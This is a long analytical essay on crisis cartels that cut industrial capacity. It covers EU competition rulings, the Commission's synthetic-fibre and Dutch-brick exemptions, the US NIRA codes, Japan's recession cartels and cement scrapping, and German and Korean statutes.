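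Later rulings have clarified the test for restrictions by object without helping the processors much. In *Generics (UK)*, decided in January 2020, a drug company had paid makers of generic versions to settle patent disputes and stay off the market. The Court of Justice held that such a deal restricts competition by object if the payment can be explained only by the parties' interest in not competing. Companies may point to benefits for competition even when a court is deciding this question, but the benefits must be proven, specific to the agreement and large enough to raise a reasonable doubt about whether it is sufficiently harmful. A few months later, in *Budapest Bank*, the Court required reliable and robust experience showing that agreements of the type in question are harmful by nature, and doubted that such experience existed for the card fees in that case. In *European Superleague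 Company* (2023), it included horizontal cartels that limit production capacity among the clearest examples of restrictions by object.

BIDS would therefore probably lose again today, though the court would probably have to address the exports and the powerful retailers, which the 2008 judgment passed over. The processors could present their lower costs as a benefit to competition, as *Generics* allows. But McKechnie, the judge most sympathetic to them, found no proof that consumers would share in the savings, so the savings seem unlikely to raise a reasonable doubt. Payments to competitors for leaving the market also look much like the payments in *Generics*.

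The result is less certain for a milder scheme. Suppose three small processors with 10% of the market agreed that one of them would close and left its plant free for anyone to buy. In 2008 the Court's broad language about independence would probably have been enough to condemn them. Now they could argue that courts have little experience of such agreements and that an authority should have to prove their effects. They might win, but a cut by such small firms would do little to reduce an industry's surplus capacity.

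## How the European Commission exempted cuts in synthetic fibres and Dutch bricks

The Irish beef processors could cite two precedents. The European Commission had allowed the main producers of synthetic fibres in 1984, and of Dutch bricks in 1994, to close plants by agreement. It did so under a policy it had adopted during the recession of the early 1980s and a procedure that no longer exists.

### The policy of 1982

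By late 1982 Europe was in the fourth year of its worst recession since the war, and competition policy was under attack. In a speech at the time, the European Commission discussed whether enforcement should become less strict in a downturn. The official position was that cartels and state aid remained banned, with exemptions. The Commission said when presenting its competition report for 1982 that these exemptions left it some discretion.

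In that report the Commission explained how it would use this discretion in an industry with too much capacity. The surplus had to be structural. The agreement had to aim solely at a coordinated reduction of capacity and leave each company free to make its other decisions independently. Companies could not fix prices or set sales quotas alongside the closures, and governments could not use state aid to keep surplus plants running.

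These limits make economic sense because a quota or a fixed price lets a company earn more while keeping its idle plant, so it has less reason to close anything. State aid has the same effect.

### Synthetic fibres

The main European makers of synthetic fibres first tried to cut capacity together in 1978, and they also planned to share the market. That July, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, the MP John Biffen asked the British government about what he took to be the Commission's proposals for "capacity limitation and market sharing" across the Community. The minister replied that the producers had agreed the arrangements and that the Commission had not yet asked governments to endorse them.

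Another MP said that producers would pay fines for capacity above their limits (Hansard, 1980). The minister was asked how this would affect prices and could not say. After objections to the agreement, the producers signed a new one in October 1982 to reduce capacity. Three months later, MPs who asked about it put the planned cut at half a million tonnes (Hansard, 1983).

Surplus capacity was large. The market for polyester yarn, one of the products covered, had been shrinking since 1978. In 1983 the industry used well below 70% of its capacity, according to an estimate in a European Commission state aid decision. Most producers were losing money on polyester. The agreed cuts were to continue until the end of 1985.

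An industry that runs at 70% of capacity has to scrap about 18% of its plant to reach 85%. The closures reduce the amount by which it could raise output without building new plant from 43% to 18%. Unlike under a quota, each producer can still take customers from the others, but it has less reason to cut its price because it has less idle plant to fill.

The exemption came on 4 July 1984, in the European Commission's *Synthetic fibres* (1984). The Commission began from the principle that each company should judge for itself when surplus plant has become too expensive to keep. In this industry, it found, market forces had not removed enough. It then applied the four conditions:

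- The first condition requires better production. Producers would stop paying for idle plant, run the rest more fully and concentrate on the fibres they made best. The Commission also counted the chance to plan retraining and new jobs for redundant workers.
- To meet the second, a fair share for consumers, the Commission relied on the prospect of a healthier industry, with competition protecting customers in the meantime.
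- For the third, that the restrictions be indispensable, it mattered that the agreement dealt only with capacity and lasted a limited time.
- Competition would survive, as the fourth requires, because the producers still sold independently and faced outside producers and other textile fibres.

The point about workers is hard to fit into the first condition, since easing redundancies does not improve the production of fibres. It was also up to the companies to ease the redundancies. In January 1983 the British industry minister, Kenneth Baker, declined to consult the trade unions about the agreement because governments were not parties to it.

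The ban on state aid was also hard to enforce. A Community code had prohibited aid for new fibre capacity since 1977. But in August 1983, less than a year into the agreement, a new company in Belgium started business with 550 million francs of public money. The money was part of a larger aid proposal that the European Commission considered a breach of the code. Closures by other companies benefit customers and the remaining producers less if a government then pays for a new plant.

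### Dutch bricks

On 29 April 1994, the Commission exempted the Dutch brick producers' agreement, known as Stichting Baksteen after their foundation, for the five years from 1992 to 1997. In passages quoted by the European Ombudsman (2008), the Commission had found that brick consumption fell for a lasting reason. Builders were replacing load-bearing brick walls with concrete and steel, and other brickwork with sheet materials, because these were cheaper and technically better.

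In 1994 the Commission took more cartel decisions than ever before and imposed record fines, with cases in cement, steel beams and cartonboard, according to its competition report for that year. But it also took into account the need to support restructuring, according to CORDIS's *Commission publishes 1994 report on competition policy*.

The Commission's reasoning on bricks closely followed its fibre decision. Closing surplus plant would save upkeep costs and let the remaining kilns run closer to capacity, and the companies could manage the redundancies in an orderly way. Customers would again benefit in the long run from a healthier industry. Competition from concrete and steel helped the producers less than one might expect on the fourth condition, because the Commission had defined the market as bricks alone.

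The Commission was stricter about information. It required the producers not to disclose individual figures for output or deliveries to each other, directly or through a trustee or other third party. They could exchange totals. Suppose three companies sold 30, 30 and 40 million bricks, and each knows only its own sales and the total of 100 million. Each can work out what the other two sold together, but not which of them gained customers. With individual figures, a company that lost customers would know whom to retaliate against. If there are only two companies, each can work out the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total.

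The decision described the agreement as covering construction bricks "excluding more expensive facing bricks" (bricks made for the visible side of a wall), but the producers had written to the Commission in 1992 that the restructuring concerned only facing bricks. Konrad (2002), a German member of the European Parliament, stated in the question *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry* that the Dutch industry made hardly any other kind. In 2003 the Commission admitted that its wording could mislead, but maintained that the exemption had covered facing bricks, partly because producers can switch from one type to another.

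Neither decision contains much analysis. The Competition Authority counted 55 short paragraphs in the fibres decision and 45 in the bricks decision, and noted that the Commission's 2004 guidelines cite neither decision. It also thought both decisions misapplied the third condition, because the Commission had asked whether the restrictions were indispensable to closing plants rather than to the efficiency gains. This criticism seems right, and the error makes the decisions much less useful as precedents.

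### Did customers gain from a healthier industry?

Both decisions are weakest on the second condition. An industry becomes healthier by earning more, either by cutting costs or by charging higher prices. In the earlier example of four identical firms, closing one plant raised the price from 36 to 40, and the savings in upkeep did not lower it.

The Commission argued that customers would recoup their losses later. Suppose the price stays at 40 for five years and then falls for ten. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a customer who buys the same amount every year breaks even only if the price in those ten years is about 33, well below the 36 that four firms would have charged. Three firms would charge 33 only if the cost of making each unit had fallen from 20 to about 11. The 2004 guidelines allow benefits to arrive late but require them to be larger to make up for the delay.

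A better argument compares the agreement with what would have happened without it. Firms that lose money every year will not all survive. If one of the four would have left after two years anyway, customers lose only two years of lower prices under the agreement. If a long price war would have ruined two of them, leaving a price of 46.7, customers are better off with the agreement. But this second case does not fit the Commission's own diagnosis that too little capacity was leaving the market. Plants may stay open for years and then close several at a time, but the Commission would have needed evidence that this was likely.

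The later history of the two industries is of only limited help in judging the agreements. Polyester yarn prices were still very depressed in 1983, according to the estimate for that product, so the agreement was not costing customers much in its first year or so. The fibre surplus does not seem to have ended permanently. In December 1993 the Commission opened proceedings over British aid to a fibre company, under a code that by then allowed aid only if it led to a significant reduction in capacity (European Commission, 1994). The industry was also consolidating by other means. Rhône-Poulenc and Snia notified a joint venture in fibres in July 1993, and the Commission cleared it in September in *Rhône Poulenc / SNIA (II)* (European Commission, 1993).

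There is more evidence on bricks, though most of it comes from an interested party. According to the European Ombudsman (2001), a German brick trader that blamed the Dutch producers for the loss of all its assets complained to the Commission in September 1999. It alleged that the producers had raised prices by nearly 60% during the exemption, while the prices of building materials in general rose by 15%. If that is accurate, bricks became almost 40% more expensive relative to other building materials. The trader later added that brick prices had already risen 30% between 1990 and 1993. The producers had justified two of those increases, of just over 7% each, by the cost of restructuring. Customers would then have paid for the closures and also had fewer plants to buy from.

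The trader also disputed that there had been a crisis. By its figures, sales of Dutch bricks grew by 37% between 1985 and 1990. It claimed that the producers had made their cuts in 1990, two years before they asked for an exemption, and that during the exemption new capacity opened in the Netherlands and just across the Belgian border.

The Commission sent about 120 requests for information. It concluded that the producers had exchanged only lawful aggregate figures, and that there was no evidence of cuts in 1990. The agreement did not stop the parties from expanding in Belgium, and the Commission regarded any new capacity as a matter for them to resolve. It did not deny that prices had risen, but suggested that the building boom in eastern Germany could explain the increase.

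The exemption assumed that the surplus would last, but by the Commission's own account demand was strong enough to push up prices while the agreement was in force, so the closed plants might have been useful. The boom also doesn't explain why brick prices would have risen faster than those of other building materials, if the trader's figures are right. None of this shows how much of the price rise the closures caused. But producers who had promised customers a fair share of the benefit should have been able to point to some benefit, and the Commission identified none in its replies, as the Ombudsman recorded them.

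The industry became more concentrated in the same period. In June 1996, while the exemption was still in force, the Commission's decision in *Creditanstalt/Koramic/Wienerberger* (1996) cleared a deal that put the brick makers Wienerberger and Terca under the same joint control. Konrad complained in 2002 that a small number of companies dominated the Dutch market and that prices had risen dramatically.

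The Commission rejected the trader's complaint in April 2008, more than eight years after receiving it, because it found no Community interest in investigating further. The European Ombudsman found part of the delay very difficult to understand.

### The end of notification

The notification procedure that applied until 2004 was slow. The fibre producers waited 21 months from signing their agreement to the decision, by which time more than half of its term had passed. The brick producers waited 19 months after applying in September 1992. But notification protected companies from fines for what they did while they waited, and the Commission could use the time to get clauses changed.

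Regulation 1/2003 replaced this system with self-assessment from May 2004. Companies normally lose the benefit of Article 101(3) if the facts change and the four conditions no longer hold. But under the Commission's guidelines, as the Competition Authority explains, an authority judges an irreversible agreement only on the facts at the time the companies carried it out. A company that has demolished a factory therefore does not break the law merely because demand later recovers. It can still be fined if it misjudged the conditions at the time of the demolition.

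No industry-wide capacity cut seems to have been approved under Article 101(3) since the Dutch bricks case. In December 1986, the European Commission's *ENI/Montedison* (1987) exempted a narrower deal between two Italian chemical groups, which closed, reduced or converted some of their plants while reorganising their businesses. In December 1993 the Commission authorised joint financing of steel closures, but under the separate coal and steel treaty.

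A scheme among shipping lines between Europe and Asia failed in 1999. It capped each line's capacity at the number of eastbound container slots the line would otherwise have offered, less a percentage. According to the European Commission's decision, a line that exceeded its cap in any three-month period could have to pay a charge. The slots stayed on the ships, so the lines kept paying for capacity they had agreed not to use. *Competition law enforcement in times of crisis* (Smits, 2013) recounts that the national authority gave a negative opinion in 2010 on a plan to lay up Dutch barges temporarily. The Irish beef processors withdrew their claim in January 2011.

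The lack of approvals is weaker evidence than it would have been before 2004, because a lawful scheme no longer has to leave a public record. Most of an industry probably could not close a fifth of its plants unnoticed, but a deal between two or three companies might well go unreported.

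## Industry-written output limits under the NIRA codes

In June 1933 the US Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA), which suspended antitrust law for industries that wrote themselves a code and raised wages. This went much further than the European Commission, which exempted crisis agreements one at a time and required companies to keep setting their own prices. The Act's supporters believed that cut-throat competition had caused the Depression. By 1934 codes covered more than 500 industries, which accounted for nearly 80% of private non-farm employment, as Cole and Ohanian report in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004).

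### How a code became law

Under the *National Industrial Recovery Act*, an industry could turn its own rules into law as follows:

1. A trade association drafted a code of fair competition and applied to the President for approval.
2. The President could approve it if the association truly represented the trade and admitted members fairly, and if the code was not designed to promote monopoly or oppress small firms.
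3. An approved code bound every firm in the industry, including those outside the association. A breach was a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $500, and each day counted as a separate offence.
4. Conduct that complied with the code was exempt from antitrust law until sixty days after the Act expired, which it was due to do in two years.

In return, employers had to accept collective bargaining and the minimum wages and maximum hours that the President approved. The Act also gave the industries power over outsiders, which private cartels rarely have. The President could also restrict imports that threatened to undermine a code.

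The Act's aims on output conflicted. Congress wanted industry to use its existing capacity as fully as possible, but it allowed restrictions on production that were "temporarily required". It also banned monopolistic practices in the codes while exempting the codes from antitrust laws. Officials had little chance to resolve these conflicts because more than 700 applications arrived in the first six weeks. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) cites a historian's view that the early codes are therefore the closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

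### Two shifts a week in the cotton mills

Industries wrote 765 codes, including supplements. The most common restriction, in over 400 of them, was open price filing, under which a firm had to announce price changes in advance. Other codes limited quantities directly. The iron and steel code banned members from starting to build any new blast furnace or steelmaking capacity. Existing firms lose little from such a ban in a slump, and it protects them from newcomers when demand returns. Hosiery makers had to report their shipments weekly and their production, stocks and equipment changes monthly.

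The cotton textile code barred mills from running their productive machinery for more than two 40-hour shifts a week. Suppose two mills each have 1,000 looms, and each loom weaves 5 yards an hour. Mill A has been running three shifts and weaving 600,000 yards a week, while mill B has been running one shift and weaving 200,000. Under the code, each may weave up to 400,000 yards a week, so A must cut its output by a third, while B may double its output. If each mill's looms and buildings cost $12,000 a week whether or not the looms run, A's fixed cost rises from 2 cents a yard to 3.

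The rule was therefore hardest on the mills that used their plant most fully. It did not remove the surplus capacity, since no mill had to close and every loom stood idle for at least 88 hours a week. Mill A could have recovered its lost output by buying another 500 looms, so a limit on hours needs to be paired with a limit on new machinery.

Roosevelt first approved the code on July 9, 1933, for four months unless he renewed it. The manufacturers asked him to drop the time limit, and a week later he gave final approval in *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933). That November he refused an application for exemption from the machine-hour rule, according to the catalogue entry for an order in the series *Codes of fair competition* (1933).

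The industry committee that administered the code could also recommend new rules. On the committee's recommendation, a February 1934 amendment to the *Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1934) applied the limit of two 40-hour shifts to finishing machinery at mills that wove and finished their own wide sheeting. Other orders, listed in the official collection *Codes of Fair Competition*, cut machine hours further for makers of wide bed sheeting and fine goods.

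According to Cole and Ohanian's data, cotton workers' wages rose 42% relative to the general price level between February and December 1933, and wholesale textile prices rose 49% relative to the price of consumer services. The machine-hour limit doesn't account for all of these increases, because the code also raised pay and a separate farm programme was pushing up the price of raw cotton. By May 1935, textile prices had lost about a third of their gain.

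### The Blue Eagle and the compliance crisis

Mill A's owner would still have wanted to run the third shift. At a profit of 1 cent a yard, the extra 200,000 yards would earn $2,000 a week, or $400 for each of five working days. A fine of $500 a day would deter the owner if it were sure to be imposed, but not if the owner thought the chance of being fined was less than 80%.

Taylor and Klein write this calculation as a condition for obeying a code:

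θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ D + γ

Here D is the extra profit from breaking the cartel's rules while others keep them, and γ is the cost of complying, mainly the higher wages. F is the legal penalty, and θ₂ is the firm's estimate of the chance of incurring it. B is the business a firm would lose without the Blue Eagle, an emblem that only complying firms could display, and θ₁ is the chance of losing the emblem. The government had asked consumers to shop only where they saw the Blue Eagle. The head of the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which ran the system, regarded losing it as worse than any "puny fine".

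The Blue Eagle, the emblem of compliance with the codes, seems to have worked for a few months. In a sample of advertisements from eight newspapers, up to 44% carried it in the autumn of 1933, but the share fell to about 22% by January 1934 and 5% a year later. Complaints about breaches of trade rules peaked in April and May 1934. The local compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned in December 1933, saying that Washington had done nothing about the cases it sent. The board estimated that only 30% of the city's firms were complying, though almost all displayed the emblem.

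The NRA's field offices handled 155,102 complaints, and 564 cases reached the courts, or one for every 275 complaints. Taylor and Klein argue that enforcement was weak from the start and that firms gradually realized this. An official of the lumber code likewise said that a few unpunished violations encouraged neighbours to do the same, until the code was practically ineffective by June 1934. The newspaper data fit this account, since complaints were higher when fewer advertisements carried the emblem (a correlation of −0.61). But Taylor and Klein acknowledge that firms may also have dropped the emblem because the codes were already failing.

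A statute can legalise a cartel without making its members comply with the agreement. The lysine producers had a rule that made cheating unprofitable, even though no statute authorised their cartel.

### Why the Supreme Court struck the codes down

The Supreme Court ended the code system on May 27, 1935, in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. et al. v. United States*, a case that did not involve output limits. The Schechter company slaughtered chickens in Brooklyn and sold them to local shops and butchers. A federal court had convicted the company and its owners on eighteen counts of violating the Live Poultry Code, which regulated wages, hours and selling practices, and on one count of conspiracy. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions.

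The Supreme Court struck down the code system partly because Congress had delegated too much of its lawmaking power. Under the Constitution, Congress may leave details to others but must decide the policy itself. The Act never defined "fair competition", and its general aims left the President free to approve almost any rule an industry proposed. Chief Justice Hughes also rejected the argument that trade associations' knowledge of their industries entitled them to make law.

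The other ground was the limit on Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. Most of the chickens had come from other states, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that their interstate journey ended in New York, and that the company's wages and local sales affected interstate commerce only indirectly. When the government cited the economic emergency, the Court answered that extraordinary conditions may call for extraordinary remedies but do not create or enlarge constitutional power.

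Congress wrote the antitrust laws and may make exceptions to them, as the Court pointed out in *Socony-Vacuum*, so Cole and Ohanian are mistaken when they write that the Court ruled as it did in *Schechter* mainly because the NIRA suspended those laws. After *Schechter*, the safer course for Congress was to set the standard itself and have a public body apply it, as it did for coal prices in 1937. The ruling on commerce has mattered much less since that year, when the Court began to read the federal commerce power more broadly.

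### What the codes did to output and prices

The most direct evidence on output comes from *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Taylor, 2007), which used monthly data on 66 industries. It found that output grew significantly more slowly in the months when a code was in force, and that industries with more complex codes restricted output more successfully. *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal* (Taylor, 2002) found that the NIRA reduced manufacturing output, which counts against the theory that cartels can expand output by making an industry more efficient. *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Schuldt and Taylor, 2018) found that industries with existing trade associations achieved larger cuts in output or larger price rises.

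Taylor and Klein followed 66 industries from 1927 to 1937, controlling for the money supply, government spending and each industry's use of capacity. Output growth fell after an industry's code took effect, but it had also fallen in the preceding months, while the industry was still negotiating the code. When they added the share of advertisements showing the Blue Eagle emblem to the analysis, the fall was concentrated in the months when the emblem was common, and the codes were associated with faster output growth.

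Because industries adopted codes at different dates, this method separates the effects of the codes from those of national events better than comparing 1932 with 1934 would. It is less good at separating the effects of collusion from those of higher wages, because every code raised pay, which would have reduced output even in an industry whose firms competed fiercely. Output may have fallen before the codes because firms began colluding early, or because they rushed to produce before wages went up and then slowed down.

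Plant-level data can show more directly how firms set prices. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, used census returns from macaroni factories. The margin between price and cost did not change after the Act, but prices responded less to changes in cost and varied less between factories and over time, all of which suggest collusion. These findings are compatible. If a factory's cost rises from 80 to 88 and its price from 100 to 110, its margin is still 20% of the price, though customers pay 10% more. However, the evidence covers one small industry, and the administrator of its code spent 1934 urging the federal government to prosecute large firms for breaking the price rules.

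Cole and Ohanian use coal as a rough natural experiment. Soft-coal producers obtained a code, while producers of anthracite, or hard coal, failed to agree on one with their miners. Between April 1933 and May 1935, the price of soft coal rose 19% relative to consumer services and the price of anthracite fell 12%. The comparison is weaker because anthracite was already falling faster before the Act, by 8% between February and April 1933, compared with 2% for soft coal.

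### From single industries to the whole recovery

Cole and Ohanian mainly wanted to explain why the American economy remained so depressed after 1933. They built a model in which firms in industries making up 32% of the economy may collude if they reach a wage agreement with their workers. They set the workers' bargaining power so that wages in those industries would be 20% above the competitive level, roughly as in manufacturing in the late 1930s. They then compared the model's output with actual output, here as a percentage of trend.

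| | 1934 | 1936 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output per adult | 64 | 75 | 73 |
| Model with competition | 87 | 97 | 99 |
| Model with cartels and high wages | 77 | 86 | 87 |

Cole and Ohanian conclude that New Deal cartelization policies account for about 60% of the gap between actual output and trend. That looks a little high for the later years. In 1939 actual output was 27% below trend and the cartel model's output was 13% below, so the model accounts for just under half of the gap. The model also assumes that the policies continued after *Schechter*, which some evidence supports. Between June 1935 and May 1936, steel companies submitted identical bids to the Interior Secretary on 257 occasions, and the government did not prosecute.

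Most of the output loss in the model comes from high wages, which makes the result less relevant to crisis cartels than it might seem. Output falls 14% if a quarter of industries collude and workers face almost no competition for their jobs, but only 3% if the same industries collude and workers have no bargaining power. The smaller figure is more relevant to an ordinary crisis cartel, which doesn't promise higher wages. A simulation of this kind can show that a cause is big enough to explain a slump, but it can't show that the codes and later labour laws kept wages high, because Cole and Ohanian assumed that when they chose the bargaining power.

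Eggertsson (2012), in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, reached the opposite conclusion from Cole and Ohanian. Borrowing decisions depend on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. If the stated rate is zero and people expect prices to fall by 3% a year, the real rate is 3%, and the central bank cannot cut the stated rate any further. But if the codes lead people to expect prices to rise by 2% a year, the real rate falls to −2%, and households and firms have a reason to spend now. In Eggertsson's model, this extra demand outweighs the output lost to monopoly. Cole and Ohanian's model could not produce this effect because it has neither slow-moving prices nor a floor under interest rates.

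The argument depends on whether higher costs stimulate an economy when interest rates are stuck at zero, which economists have tested on more recent events. Wieland (2019), in *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?*, found that Japan's 2011 earthquake and disruptions to oil supply reduced output even at zero rates. Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev (2026), in *How Oil Shocks Propagate*, studied news about oil supply in Japan, Britain and the United States, and found that bad news did less harm at zero rates than in normal times, and sometimes raised output. Ji (2021), in *The Effect of New Deal Policies Revisited*, raised a theoretical objection by showing that Eggertsson's model has another equilibrium in which the same policies reduce output.

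Eggertsson may be right about 1933, but his argument depends on cartels covering enough of the economy to change what people expect of prices in general. It would not support a cartel in a single distressed industry, where an agreement to close a few steelworks or brick kilns would only make steel or bricks more expensive.

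## Recession and structural-crisis cartels licensed by statute in Japan and Germany

The American recovery codes let industries write their own restrictions, subject to the President's approval. Japan in 1953 and West Germany in 1957 instead put a test for distressed industries in their competition statutes and had their competition authorities apply it. Japan repealed its provisions in 1999 and Germany in 2005, but South Korea adopted a comparable law for its petrochemical industry at the end of 2025.

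### Japan's recession cartels

Under the 1953 amendment to Japan's Antimonopoly Act, manufacturers in a slump could ask the Japan Fair Trade Commission for permission to form a recession cartel. They had to show that supply and demand were badly out of balance, that the product was selling below its average cost, that many producers might have to close, and that the firms could not recover by cutting costs individually. If approved, they could limit output, sales or equipment, but could fix prices only where limiting output was technically very difficult. The cartel could not go further than necessary, unduly harm consumers or stop members from leaving.

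The amendment also allowed rationalisation cartels, which did not require a slump. Firms could use them to standardise products or share technology, storage and transport. The number of exempt cartels under all Japanese statutes peaked at 1,079 in March 1966. Most belonged to small businesses or exporters, and only a small share were recession cartels.

The test for a recession cartel did not require firms to close plants. Prices in an industry with excess capacity can stay below average cost for years, so such an industry could qualify repeatedly while keeping all its capacity.

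*Excess Capacity and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions* (Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori, 2018) describes the recession cartels that Japan's cement makers formed in 1975–76, 1977 and 1983, each for about three to six months. Members cut output by 5%. The price rose each time, but the cartels did not get firms to scrap capacity. By the late 1970s the industry was using less than 70% of its capacity, and in some years less than 60%, yet capacity held steady or grew slightly until 1985.

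### Scrapping by ministry plan

Japan's parliament passed laws in 1978 and 1983 to reduce industrial capacity. The first covered 14 industries, including aluminium smelting, shipbuilding and several synthetic fibres, and the second covered more than 20. The ministry responsible for an industry, usually the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), drew up a plan for how much capacity to scrap. If firms did not scrap it on their own, the minister could instruct them to do so jointly, and the resulting cartel was exempt from antitrust law.

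The cement industry applied under the 1983 law, and MITI published its plan in August 1984. A second round followed under a 1987 law because the yen had risen sharply and the industry was losing exports and facing more imports.

| | First round (1985–86) | Second round (1988–91) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity (million tonnes a year) | 129 | 98 |
| Capacity to be scrapped | 30 | 10.7 |
| Part of this that was in use | 5 | 10.7 |
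| Share of existing capacity | 23% | 11% |

MITI and the firms negotiated how much capacity each firm would scrap. The shares were very unequal, with Chichibu Cement giving up 46.5% of its capacity in the first round and Ube Kosan 3.3%. To make this acceptable, 22 firms signed an agreement in February 1985 that paid each firm 50 yen per tonne of idle annual capacity it scrapped and 100 yen per tonne of capacity in use. The planned payments totalled 1.75 billion yen, or about $7 million at the time. The money came from a fund to which each firm contributed according to the average of its share of recent output and its expected share of the remaining capacity.

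Chichibu would keep about 6% of the remaining capacity. If its share of recent output was also 6%, it paid in about 105 million yen and received at least 251 million. If Ube's share of output likewise matched its share of remaining capacity, it paid about 190 million and received at most 36 million. The agreement also provided for audits and for penalties if a firm scrapped too little. Britain's castings makers had tried to raise a similar fund at about the same time, but few firms offered money. In Japan a ministry could order the firms to cut capacity, which probably made it easier for them to agree on the payments.

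### What the scrapping did to prices

Okazaki and colleagues examined whether joint scrapping had given the firms more market power. They used yearly data on every plant from 1970 to 1995, including its kilns, workers, capacity and output of clinker, the intermediate product that kilns make.

They first estimated how strongly demand responds to price. A high price may reduce sales, but strong demand also raises the price, so simply comparing prices with sales would mislead. They used changes in the price of gypsum, an ingredient of cement, which affect the price of cement but not builders' demand for it. Their two preferred estimates of the elasticity of demand were −0.83 and −1.11, though neither is precise. At −1.11, a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 1.1%.

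They could not observe the firms' marginal costs, so they inferred them by assuming that the firms competed on output, as in Cournot's model. This leads to a simple formula for the markup, which is the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price:

markup = (firm's share of regional output) ÷ (size of the elasticity)

A firm with 20% of a region's output has a markup of 18% if the elasticity of demand is −1.11. The average markup across all firms and years was 23% or 31%, depending on the elasticity used. Markups in 1985–86 and 1988–90 were no higher than the general trend, and the estimated changes were less than half a percentage point.

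This finding is weaker than it looks, because the method cannot detect a joint cut in which every firm reduces its output by the same percentage. Since the elasticity is the same in every year, a firm's calculated markup can change only if its market share changes. If every firm in a region cut its output by 10%, the price would rise by about 10% at an elasticity of −1.11, but the market shares and calculated markups would stay the same. Okazaki and colleagues also tried assuming that the firms had colluded in every year by producing 5% less than they would under competition, but that assumption also rules out any change in collusion when the scrapping began.

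The plan gave the firms an opportunity to collude more. It sorted 23 of them into five groups, each with a joint company for activities such as selling and transporting cement, and the groups outlasted the 1983 law. The study's estimates of average markups are 6 to 8 percentage points higher under the assumption that firms in a group set output together than under the assumption that every firm acts alone. Each estimate applies one assumption to the whole period, so neither could detect a switch from one to the other in 1985.

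The raw prices are better evidence. The national average price of cement rose noticeably during the three recession cartels but did not obviously rise during either round of scrapping. Even this is not conclusive, because the stronger yen made imported fuel cheaper, so margins could have widened without a price rise.

Customers may not have suffered, plausibly because most of the kilns scrapped in the first round were already idle, and in the second round firms moved production to their remaining kilns, whose utilization rose by 6 to 15 percentage points, to nearly 100%. Okazaki and colleagues conclude that the scrapping saved running costs without harming consumers and so raised total welfare. They did not estimate how much the producers gained, which would require knowing how long the firms would otherwise have kept the kilns.

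The study also found signs of a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the others to cut capacity. A firm was less likely to cut capacity in the year after its competitors had cut theirs. Spare capacity also did not seem to lower production costs, which would have been a non-strategic reason to keep it.

### Which kilns went, and what the result depends on

In ordinary years, firms tended to cut capacity at their less productive plants. Okazaki and colleagues measured productivity in three ways and found no statistically significant change in this pattern during the scrapping. The pattern also held when they compared plants across the whole industry rather than within each firm. But some of the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the pattern changed. When they measured output per worker, the link between low productivity and cuts almost disappeared in the first round, although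 this could be due to chance.

Other estimates for Japanese cement are less favourable. Firms with several plants tended to cut capacity at their less efficient ones, but less efficient firms were no more likely to cut than efficient firms. As a result, the industry's allocative efficiency (the extent to which production is concentrated in the most efficient producers) fell substantially. The two findings can both be true if each firm scraps its own worst kilns, because the worst kiln at an efficient firm may be better than the best kiln at an inefficient one. The plan may have reduced allocative efficiency further by helping weak firms stay in business. Okazaki and colleagues acknowledge that some inefficient firms survived because of the plan, and they did not model the decision to leave the industry.

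They give several reasons to think the policy would not work as well everywhere. Cement is a simple product made by a well-understood process, so MITI could judge which kilns were efficient. The ministry also cut about the right amount. Had it cut slightly more in the second round, demand would have exceeded capacity and the firms would have gained market power.

In fact it seems to have come very close. A construction boom began while the plan was still under way. MITI had detailed data on every kiln but had not foreseen demand three years ahead. When the firms finished scrapping in March 1991, they were already short of capacity and Japan was importing more cement. In May MITI released them from their obligations under the law.

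### Germany's stricter test

West Germany's Act against Restraints of Competition, which took effect in 1958, let the cartel authority permit an agreement among manufacturers or processors when a lasting change in demand had reduced their sales. The agreement had to be necessary for a planned adjustment of capacity to demand and had to take account of the economy as a whole and the public interest.

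The German test was in some ways harder to meet than the Japanese test for recession cartels. A temporary slump did not qualify, and firms needed a plan to reduce capacity. On the wording of the Act, an industry that had built too many plants did not qualify unless demand had also fallen permanently. That would have excluded many cases in which firms most want an agreement.

The authority granted very few permits in almost fifty years. This was probably partly because applicants had to agree on a detailed plan before they knew whether they would get permission, and firms that could agree on so much might do better to merge.

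One permit went to the makers of welded steel mesh, which builders use to reinforce concrete. The Federal Cartel Office approved their cartel in May 1983 and renewed it once before it expired in 1988. Its purpose was to reduce capacity, but members could also set delivery quotas and, for the first two years, fix prices. The European Commission's 1982 policy ruled out both quotas and price fixing.

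Higher prices in Germany attracted imports, which threatened the cartel. In 1989 the Commission fined fourteen European producers a total of about 9.5 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for agreements on prices and quotas in several countries, some of which limited sales into Germany. The largest German producer argued that it had needed to protect the authorised cartel. The permit did not excuse the agreements, since a national authority could exempt a cartel from German law but not from the treaty. If the permit had covered only the closures, the members would still have disliked imports but would have had no agreed price to defend.

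Germany abolished the exemption in July 2005, when it aligned its law with the European system of self-assessment. Since then, a German crisis cartel has had to meet the same four conditions as any other restrictive agreement.

The competition authority had a smaller role under Japan's scrapping laws than under the German system, because the ministry responsible for the industry decided how much capacity to cut. Such a ministry usually knows more about the plants than a competition authority does, but it also has more reason to want the producers to survive.

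### South Korea's petrochemical law

South Korea's petrochemical makers have been losing money since 2021, largely because China has built so much capacity. Korea's general competition law already let the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) approve cartels for restructuring in a recession, but under strict conditions that firms had rarely met. In 2024 the industry asked for a temporary exemption, and the government was reluctant to make an exception for one industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Oyster Industry Demands Temporary Exemption from Fair Trade Act*. (The Korean short form for "petrochemical" also means "oyster".)

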